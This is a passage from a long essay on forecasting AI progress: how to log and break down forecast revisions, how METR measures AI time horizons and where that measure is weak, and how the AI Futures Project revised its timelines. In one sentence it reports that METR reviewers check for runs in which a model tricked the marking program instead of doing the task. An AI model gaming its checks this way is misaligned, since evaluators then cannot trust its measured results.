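| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The people judged on process were the least accurate, and they fell further behind as the season went on. The difference was smaller for individuals than for group averages. Individuals judged on process scored about 0.018 worse than those judged on accuracy, and those in the hybrid group scored no worse. The project also had a group that it didn't hold accountable for anything, whose average forecast scored 0.41. It hadn't assigned people to that group at random, so the comparison is weak evidence that accountability helps.

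Frequent revision was one of the habits that earned process points, but rewarding it didn't produce better forecasts, which fits the earlier warning against imitating superforecasters. However, the process group learned how questions resolved but didn't see their accuracy scores until the season ended. They may have done worse because they lacked those scores rather than because they spent effort on explanations. The hybrid group's results suggest that people can write for a reader without losing much accuracy, provided they also see their scores.

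The explanations did help other people. When readers revised after seeing one, their forecasts improved 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. Chris Adams, a forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, recalls having to revise his forecast on the US Space Force budget after reading what others had written. An organiser may therefore have good reason to collect explanations even if writing them doesn't improve the writer's own next forecast.

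None of this isolates the effect of documenting a revision. That would take an experiment that randomly assigns some forecasters to explain each change and others to enter only the new number, and gives both groups the same training, scores and access to one another's work. Nobody appears to have published one. It is plausible that writing a reason improves the writer's next forecast, but the evidence comes from correlations and from experiments that changed several things at once.

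### How a log could do harm

Explaining a forecast to an audience can change the forecast. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, notes that accountability sometimes makes people conform to the views of those they answer to. An AI researcher whose colleagues all expect AGI soon may find it easier to justify moving a forecast earlier than moving it later. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve people's judgements on politically charged or highly random tasks, and sometimes worsened them. Forecasting AI catastrophe is politically charged and may also be highly random.

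Publishing a reason also gives a forecaster a position to defend, which would probably strengthen the temptation to reveal changes of mind gradually, as Nordhaus suspected economic forecasters of doing. But a written argument could lead forecasters to revise faster by making it obvious when an assumption has failed. No experiment described here measures which effect is larger for AI forecasters.

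People may also put off revising because they don't want to fill in a long form. Organisers can reduce these risks by accepting a one-line reason for small changes, keeping entries private until a round closes, and continuing to score accuracy wherever they can.

### The US intelligence standard

American intelligence agencies already require analysts to explain revisions. After the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring agencies to evaluate the quality of their analysis (National Intelligence University, 2024). Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

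One of the directive's nine tradecraft standards requires analysts to say whether a major judgement matches earlier published analysis or departs from it, and to make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led them there. They should avoid boilerplate. Recurring products, such as daily crisis reports, must note any change but needn't confirm that nothing has changed. The directive also tells analysts not to let earlier judgements constrain them unduly, and to name the developments that would change their view.

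But a forecast log needs numbers, because the directive's scale of verbal probabilities can hide revisions. "Unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, so an analyst could double a forecast from 21% to 42% without changing the word. The lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so the scale has no term for the experts' 0.3% forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

Agencies review their products every year, but a good rating mainly shows that analysts followed the standards. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, criticises the rating scale itself. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the rule about explaining changes has made intelligence judgements more accurate. The directive mostly imposes what the Good Judgment experiment called process accountability. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argued for accuracy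 metrics because agencies blamed for both missed threats and false alarms tend to respond with symbolic reforms.

### Splitting a revision into five parts

"New information or different reasoning" is a useful start, but too coarse for AI forecasts. Published reasons, such as those the AI Futures Project gives with its revised timelines, are easier to compare when the forecaster separates five kinds of change:

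| Part | What changed |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Something happened or came to light that the forecaster's existing reasoning treats as informative |
| Corrected or replaced measurement | A figure the forecaster had already used now has a different value, or a better measure has taken its place |
| Changed model or parameter | The forecaster interprets the same facts differently |
| Changed question definition | The organisers altered or clarified the wording, or the forecaster discovered a misreading |
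| Time passing | The deadline is closer and the event hasn't happened |

If part of a revision comes from a changed definition, the old and new forecasts answer different questions, so the organiser should start a new stream and exclude that part from the update magnitude. On deadline questions, the probability drifts down as the time left shrinks, which doesn't indicate a forecasting error. A corrected measurement is informative, but it isn't news of recent AI progress, and it affects everyone who relied on the old figure.

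Revisions that come from changing the model deserve the most suspicion, because a forecaster can change the model at any time. If these changes repeatedly move the forecast in the same direction, the forecaster should consider moving it further now. If they repeatedly cancel out the effect of new evidence, the forecaster may be changing the model to keep the old forecast.

To measure each part of a revision, the forecaster changes one thing at a time and records the forecast after each step. A sensible order is definition, time, measurement, evidence and then model. Changing the definition first ensures that every later step concerns the current question. The model comes last so that the forecaster judges new evidence by the reasoning they held when it arrived.

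### A sample log entry

This entry is invented, as is the Ledger test, an exam in which an AI system runs a small firm's accounts for a month.

- **Question:** Will a generally available AI system score at least 95% on the Ledger test by 31 December 2029?
- **Wording:** version 2, dated 1 March 2027
- **Previous forecast:** 49%, on 1 January 2027
- **New forecast:** 48%, on 1 July 2027
- **Comparison class:** earlier tests of long office tasks, and how many years each took to go from 40% to 95%
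- **Best argument against the change:** the May result came from a single run
- **Next expected evidence:** the best score in December. A score above 65% (40% likely) would raise the forecast to 57%, and a lower one would reduce it to 42%.

| Part | Reason | Yearly hazard | Years that count | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 20% | 3 | 49% | |
| Question definition | Systems sold only to selected firms no longer count, and general release will probably take six months longer | 20% | 2.5 | 43% | −6 |
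| Time passing | Six months without a qualifying system | 20% | 2 | 36% | −7 |
| Corrected measurement | The test's makers fixed the answer key, which raised January's best score from 40% to 46% | 23% | 2 | 41% | +5 |
| New evidence | A model released in May scored 58%, against an expected 50% | 30% | 2 | 51% | +10 |
| Model or parameter | The hardest tasks look further out of reach than assumed | 28% | 2 | 48% | −3 |

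The forecaster assumes the same hazard each year, as in the earlier deadline example, so a 20% yearly hazard gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, over three years. The hazards themselves are judgements. The line about December is a coherence check, since 0.4 × 57% + 0.6 × 42% = 48%, the current forecast.

The new evidence alone would have moved the forecast by ten points, but the changed wording and the passage of time offset nearly all of that change. Anyone who saw only the two forecasts would conclude that almost nothing had happened in six months.

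The split depends somewhat on the order in which the changes are applied. If time came last, it would account for eight points instead of seven. Forecasters who don't use a formula can get a rougher split by asking what they would have said if only one thing had changed. They should label any remainder "unexplained" rather than invent a reason for it, especially as people seem to be bad at reporting their own reasoning.

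Confirmations also need a short entry. On this model, the forecast should fall from 48% to about 44% over the three months to October. If the forecaster checks the question then and stays at 48%, they should record what offset the expected drop.

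## How far one data series should move a forecast

In the sample log entry, the forecaster raised the yearly hazard from 23% to 30% because a score on the invented Ledger test was better than expected. The size of that increase was a judgement, and the log doesn't contain enough to tell whether it was too large. When the forecast is a number on a scale, such as the speed of AI progress, forecasters can calculate the size of the change with a standard formula. They first have to state how unsure they were before the new result and how much they trust the measurement.

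### The gain formula

revision = gain × surprise

gain = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + measurement variance)

The *surprise* is the measurement minus the old forecast. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD). The prior variance describes the forecaster's uncertainty before the measurement, and the measurement variance describes the usual size of the measurement's error. The gain is 1 for a perfect measurement, which the forecaster adopts outright, and near 0 for a very noisy one. The formula is Bayes' rule when both uncertainties follow a bell curve.

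Suppose a forecaster thinks AI capability doubles 2.0 times a year, with an SD of 0.5. A new data series gives an estimate of 3.33 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.3. The gain is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74, so the forecast rises by 0.74 × 1.33 = 0.98, to 2.98 doublings a year.

This assumes that the series measures exactly what the forecaster wants to know. The standard error covers only errors within the series, such as luck in which tasks a test includes. Someone forecasting how fast AI will take over office work also has to allow for AI improving at office work and on tests at different rates. If they give the difference between the two rates an SD of 0.6, the measurement variance becomes 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, because independent variances add. The gain falls to 0.36 and the new forecast is 2.48.

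| Treatment of the series | Gain | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 2.00 | 6.0 months | 4.0x |
| Allowance for the gap | 0.36 | 2.48 | 4.8 months | 5.6x |
| Face value | 0.74 | 2.98 | 4.0 months | 7.9x |
| Adopted outright | 1 | 3.33 | 3.6 months | 10.1x |

The allowance for the gap matters more here than the quality of the series. If the testers halved their standard error to 0.15, which would take about four times as many tasks, the forecast would rise only from 2.48 to 2.53. A forecaster who never thinks about the gap in effect assumes it is zero. If they always used a gain of 0.74 where 0.36 was right, b in the economists' regression of errors on revisions would be about −0.5, which indicates a clear overreaction.

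The 0.6 represents a difference whose direction is unknown. If the forecaster has reason to think test scores improve faster than office work, say by half a doubling a year, they should subtract that amount first. The surprise is then 0.83 instead of 1.33, and the forecast rises only to 2.30.

### A second series with the same faults

Suppose a second benchmark also comes out at 3.33, with the same standard error and the same allowance for the gap. If its errors were independent of the first one's, averaging the two would halve the measurement variance to 0.225 and raise the forecast from 2.48 to 2.70.

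But both benchmarks may consist of tasks that a computer can mark, and AI companies may train their models heavily on such tasks. In that case both benchmarks have the same gap, and averaging them reduces only the 0.09, to 0.045. The measurement variance is then 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.405, and the forecast rises to 2.51. The second benchmark moves the forecast by 0.03 rather than 0.23. A hundred benchmarks of this kind would raise it only to 2.55.

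In general, if the errors of any two series have a correlation of ρ, then n series are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is 0.36 ÷ 0.45 = 0.8, so two series are worth 1.1, and no number of them is worth more than 1.25.

AI benchmarks probably share many of their errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and would like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI news publication, argues that agreement among benchmarks is weak evidence that the trend is sound, because other benchmarks often also rely on guessed human completion times and unrealistic tasks, and the leading companies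 train for all of them.

I think the critic is right about the gap but overstates the case for the standard error. Agreement between benchmarks rules out some faults, such as a few broken tasks in one of them, but it can't show how far all of them differ from ordinary work. To estimate that, a forecaster needs different kinds of evidence, such as company records or revenue, even if each is noisier than a benchmark.

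### How METR measures a time horizon

AI forecasters argue about METR's time horizon more than about any other data series. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, using a success rate of 50%.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, automatically marked problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

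An AI model then attempts each task several times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the marking program instead of doing the work. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model's 50% horizon is four hours, its 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 but only 24 minutes when β is 0.6, so the 80% figure depends heavily on β.

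Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. Models are usually several times faster at tasks they can do. The model's success rate averages about 50% across tasks of that length, but its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

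### Doubts about individual horizons

METR has never had many long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, December 2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered at the time, so solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which AI companies have commercial reasons to train on anyway.

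Version 1.1 of the suite, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 that take a person eight hours or more instead of 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The change shows how much the choice of tasks matters, because METR re-estimated models that had not themselves changed:

| Measure | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A November 2023 version of GPT-4 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
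| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time, 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time, 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure in the last column rests partly on old estimates, since METR didn't re-run the models from before 2023. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year, which implies a standard error of about 0.3, as in the invented case. But the new task suite alone raised the estimate from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year, about two standard errors, for mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who allows only for the published standard error is therefore likely to be overconfident, even about the kind of task METR measures.

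The suite has also become too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

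When few tasks are hard enough for a model to fail, its estimated horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Alexander Barry of METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. The formula predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

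A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. The fitting program included a *regularisation* term, a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR removed it on 3 March 2026, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. In a forecasting log this would count as a corrected measurement, and its effect on the trend is modest. If a series had doubled every four months for two years, a 20% cut at the recent end would reduce 6 doublings to about 5.7 and lengthen the doubling time from 4.0 months to 4.2.

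Barry's research note goes through the other weak points:

| Source of doubt | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually 5–10% either way, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0–60% possible |

The last row reflects how much people vary in the time they take on the same task. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. Most of the corrections have the opposite effect on 80% horizons, which other reasonable curves can double.

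Most of these adjustments would lower the best models' 50% horizons, but Barry finds that reasonable choices generally give estimates within METR's wide intervals. Multiplying all the reductions together would be a mistake, because several correct the same overlong tail.

### What the reanalyses found

Two outside analyses in the autumn of 2026 tested the series further. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

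They found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. Their models predicted held-out results better than the standard method did on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

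Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So METR's line tracks rising ability on these tasks well, even over the stretch where minutes of human work are a misleading unit. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks could contain another flat or steep stretch, which nobody can detect from the present data.

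In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November), ErnestScribbler (2026) focused on the times humans took to complete tasks. METR treats each time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Counting those failures raised horizons by 28–47%, which offsets some of the reductions on Barry's list. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

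The doubling time is stable because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope, and the analysis couldn't test one such error. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, its time estimates for long tasks are too short, and true growth has been faster than the graph implies. If those estimates are too long, as Barry suspects, growth has been slower. A twofold error that built up over two years would turn 6 doublings into 5 or 7, for a doubling time of 4.8 or 3.4 months instead of 4.0. The same error would matter much less over the whole series since 2019.

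### Longer tasks and messier work

METR published its next version on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds longer tasks and has a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 3.33 doublings a year, as in the invented case. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

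The longer tasks should reduce the saturation problem. The judgement tasks suggest that the gap between what the series measures and what people want to forecast is still wide. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the original paper's main authors, had already noted that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap for research work. He compares METR-style horizons, inferred from models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

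A constant gap of that size shifts dates but doesn't change the rate of progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI would reach a given horizon on company work about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark. A widening gap is more serious, because AI's horizon on real work would then be growing more slowly than the series. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations implied. But his evidence covers only four months at one company, and he compares it with horizons that he inferred from an index rather than measured. I would treat it as a good reason for a wide allowance, but not yet as a measurement of the difference between the two growth rates.

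### The parts of the series that deserve weight

The slope over several years deserves the most weight. It has held up through a new task suite, a software correction and two reanalyses, and Kwa considers it more important than the exact horizon of any model. The slope since 2023 or 2024 also deserves weight, but less, because it depends more on the choice of tasks and on long tasks that nobody has timed.

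A single model's 50% horizon is accurate to within a factor of about two, and less accurate near the top of the suite. That is enough to distinguish a model with a 10-minute horizon from one with a 2-hour horizon, but not a new record from a model slightly below it. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The exact 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon because it depends on the fitted slope.

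How much these errors matter depends on the question. For models to go from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours, about a month of work, the horizon must double 3.8 times. That takes 15 months at one doubling every four months and 27 months at one every seven. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by only four to seven months, but a forecast of the longest horizon this December is also wrong by a factor of two.

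Long-range extrapolation also depends on the choice of growth curve. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of curve to the version 1.1 data. All four fit the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project's timelines model, where changing the setting for how quickly doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. METR's data contain little information about that setting, so a new data point should hardly change the estimate of it.

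A forecaster can set the gain according to what is being forecast. Someone predicting METR's own result for next year needs no allowance for a gap unless the task suite changes, so a gain of around 0.7 may be reasonable. For a forecast of how fast AI will take over office work, the allowance should be at least the 0.6 in the invented case, and the gain should be a third or less. For the probability of an AI catastrophe, a faster trend mainly affects when dangerous systems could arrive and provides little evidence about whether they would be safe.

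### Recognising a change of trend

Adjusting a forecast only slightly in response to new data protects forecasters against noise, but it can make them miss a real change. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3x in a year. If they double every four months, they grow 8x, and after two years the faster trend is about six times higher.

The evidence for a faster trend accumulated slowly. METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this (*METR Time Horizons*). In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before but not much faster. By January 2026, METR's version 1.1 had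 reduced the doubling-time estimate for the period since 2023 to 131 days.

A forecaster in that position should consider both possibilities, that something changed in 2024 and that nothing did, and give each a probability that is revised as results arrive. This is better than settling on a doubling time halfway between four and seven months, because each possibility leads to a definite prediction. The gain formula always produces a compromise because it assumes a single bell curve.

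How much one new result can separate them depends on how far apart the predictions are compared with the noise. If the predictions differ by d doublings and the noise has an SD of s, a result exactly on the faster trend multiplies the odds in its favour by

e^(d² ÷ 2s²)

If a horizon's 95% confidence interval extends a factor of two either way, its standard deviation is about half a doubling. Measuring growth takes two horizons, one at the start and one at the end, so if their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the measured growth, s, is about 0.7 doublings. The last column below uses a prior probability of 20% that the trend has sped up.

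| Months since the first reading | Growth on 7-month trend | Growth on 4-month trend | Odds multiplied by | New probability of the faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3x | 1.7x | 1.1 | 22% |
| 6 | 1.8x | 2.8x | 1.5 | 28% |
| 12 | 3.3x | 8.0x | 5.4 | 57% |
| 18 | 5.9x | 22.6x | 45 | 92% |

For the first six months, even a result exactly on the faster trend is weak evidence, and the forecaster should keep considering both explanations. After a year, one result can shift most of the probability. As a rough rule, a single result becomes strong evidence once the predictions differ by about twice the noise, which takes 13 months here, but only if it is close to one of the two predictions. Growth of about 5x in a year would be midway between them and leave the odds unchanged.

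The real series passed this test fairly early. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. The seven-month trend predicts 2.4x growth over that time, and the four-month trend predicts 4.8x. With the same noise, the result favours the faster trend by about 5 to 1, which raises a 20% probability for that trend to about 56%. The original report had already suggested a possible doubling time of three to five months, so nobody chose the faster trend to fit the new results. The six early data points couldn't establish a change, but they gave forecasters a specific hypothesis to test.

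By contrast, one model's striking result can be weak evidence about the trend. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the record from about 5 hours to 12. That jump favours the four-month trend by only about 1.2 to 1 if we allow for the wide intervals on both figures and treat their errors as independent. The true ratio is somewhat higher because both models attempted the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared. But the evidence is still weak, because the two trends differ by only about a quarter of a doubling over two and a half months.

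Even so, Cotra was right to revise her forecast substantially when it appeared. In January 2026 her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent speed-up was real. Seven weeks later she thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

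Her first forecast implied only one more doubling in the ten months after Opus 4.6. Even the slower trend would give an increase from 12 hours to about 32 in that time, and the faster one would give an increase to 68. She could therefore raise the forecast substantially without deciding which trend was right. A forecast above 100 hours requires a doubling time of about 3.3 months, so it depends much more on the speed-up continuing. Her other evidence supported going that high, since AI agents had by then written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

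A forecaster who uses the gain formula year after year can also become too stubborn. Each measurement reduces the prior variance, so the next one has a lower gain. In the face-value version of the invented case, with an independent measurement every year, the gain falls from 0.74 to 0.42, 0.30 and 0.23. This decline is correct if the speed of progress never changes. If the speed can drift from year to year, the forecaster should add some variance back before each new measurement. If the yearly drift has an SD of 0.3, the gain settles at 0.62. This guards against the underreaction that Massey and Wu found in unstable settings.

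Comparisons over time also have to use one version of the task suite. In January 2026, comparing an old doubling-time estimate of 165 days with the new one of 131 days would have shown an acceleration that came largely from the change of tasks. The comparison relevant to whether progress sped up is within the original suite, which already had a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, against 196 days overall.

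The trend could change again in either direction. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, uses a sizeable share of computing budgets. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because AI is helping with the research. With noise of 0.7 doublings, a return from a four-month to a seven-month doubling time would take about 13 months to become clear from a single new result, while a jump to a two-month doubling time would take less than six months.

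## Revisions published by named AI forecasters, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes forecasts of AI progress every few months and explains its changes. During 2025 its members moved their forecast dates later, then in April, August and November 2026 they moved them earlier. The November revision relied heavily on METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

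The group has forecast several milestones, and a date for one can't be subtracted from a date for another:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman coder | Similar to an Automated Coder but somewhat more capable |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
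| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

### Longer forecasts in 2025

The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed story in which AI automates coding by the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence during that year. Events in the story happen sooner than in its authors' median forecasts, and they considered some of its details unlikely. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story.

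Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, look back at the forecasting model behind the story. That model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in it.

In December 2025 the group released its new AI Futures Model. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland's timeline had clearly lengthened, since he now expected the easier milestone later than he had once expected the harder one, but the change of milestone makes it impossible to say exactly how much.

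The group also compares the pace of events with its story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the story's pace. The story has coding automated about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until the end of 2027. In July the group raised its estimate to about 75%, which would shorten the time to 28 months and move the date to August 2027.

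The grade depends a lot on how one calculates it. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately. A graph published with the story also contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of the curve the group says it should have drawn.

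The individual results were mixed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gives to research software work (its *uplift*) was well below the prediction, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 uplift. That correction is a good reason to lower the grade, but it doesn't mean that AI progress slowed during 2025.

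### Sorting the reasons given in April 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came out on 2 April. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The group listed its reasons, which can be sorted with the categories suggested earlier for a forecasting log:

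| Reason | Type of change |
|---|---|
| METR results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New evidence |
| Rapid adoption of coding agents, with Claude Code's annualised revenue above $2.5 billion by early February | New evidence |
| A switch to version 1.1 of METR's task suite | Measurement |
| Current doubling time of the time horizon cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland) | Parameter, prompted by both of the above METR changes and by further analysis |
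| 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo) | Parameter, prompted by Opus 4.6 |

The group also gave some weight to its grading of *AI 2027*, and a little to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI research would soon be automated.

A simple exponential gives a rough idea of which parameter change mattered more. The best 80% time horizon was then about 1.5 hours. Three years of work is about 6,000 hours, which is about 12 doublings longer. At 5.5 months per doubling, that takes 66 months. Cutting the doubling time to 4 months shortens the wait to 48 months, and lowering the requirement to one year of work shortens it further to about 42. The group's real model is more complicated and gives earlier dates, but the change in doubling time probably mattered more.

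Much of that change could have come from METR's new tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3 for mostly the same models. Those figures almost exactly match the old and new parameters. It made sense for Kokotajlo and Lifland to use the better measurement. But readers who saw their dates move by a year and a half might have thought that AI had surged ahead in early 2026, when part of the revision reflected a new estimate of how fast AI had progressed in earlier years.

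Kokotajlo also counted Opus 4.6 more than once. It added a data point, supported a shorter doubling time, and led him to lower the requirement. METR's estimate for the model was very uncertain, and if it was too high, at least two of his inputs were wrong in the same direction.

### New methods and a new condition in August

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published their next revision on 16 August and said their forecasts hadn't changed much. These were their dates for an Automated Coder:

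| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median was about seven months earlier than in April, which cut the wait that remained in August by about a third.

The group's main change was to add coding uplift and revenue to its forecasting method, giving uplift the most weight. It had been using METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would need to be, but nobody knows what time horizon that milestone requires, or whether any finite one would be enough.

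The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so that

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

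The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, 1.2x gives a date in May 2029 and 4x gives September 2027. Staff surveys are weak evidence of uplift. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

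The revenue method extrapolates from the past relationship between AI companies' revenue and their models' capabilities. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

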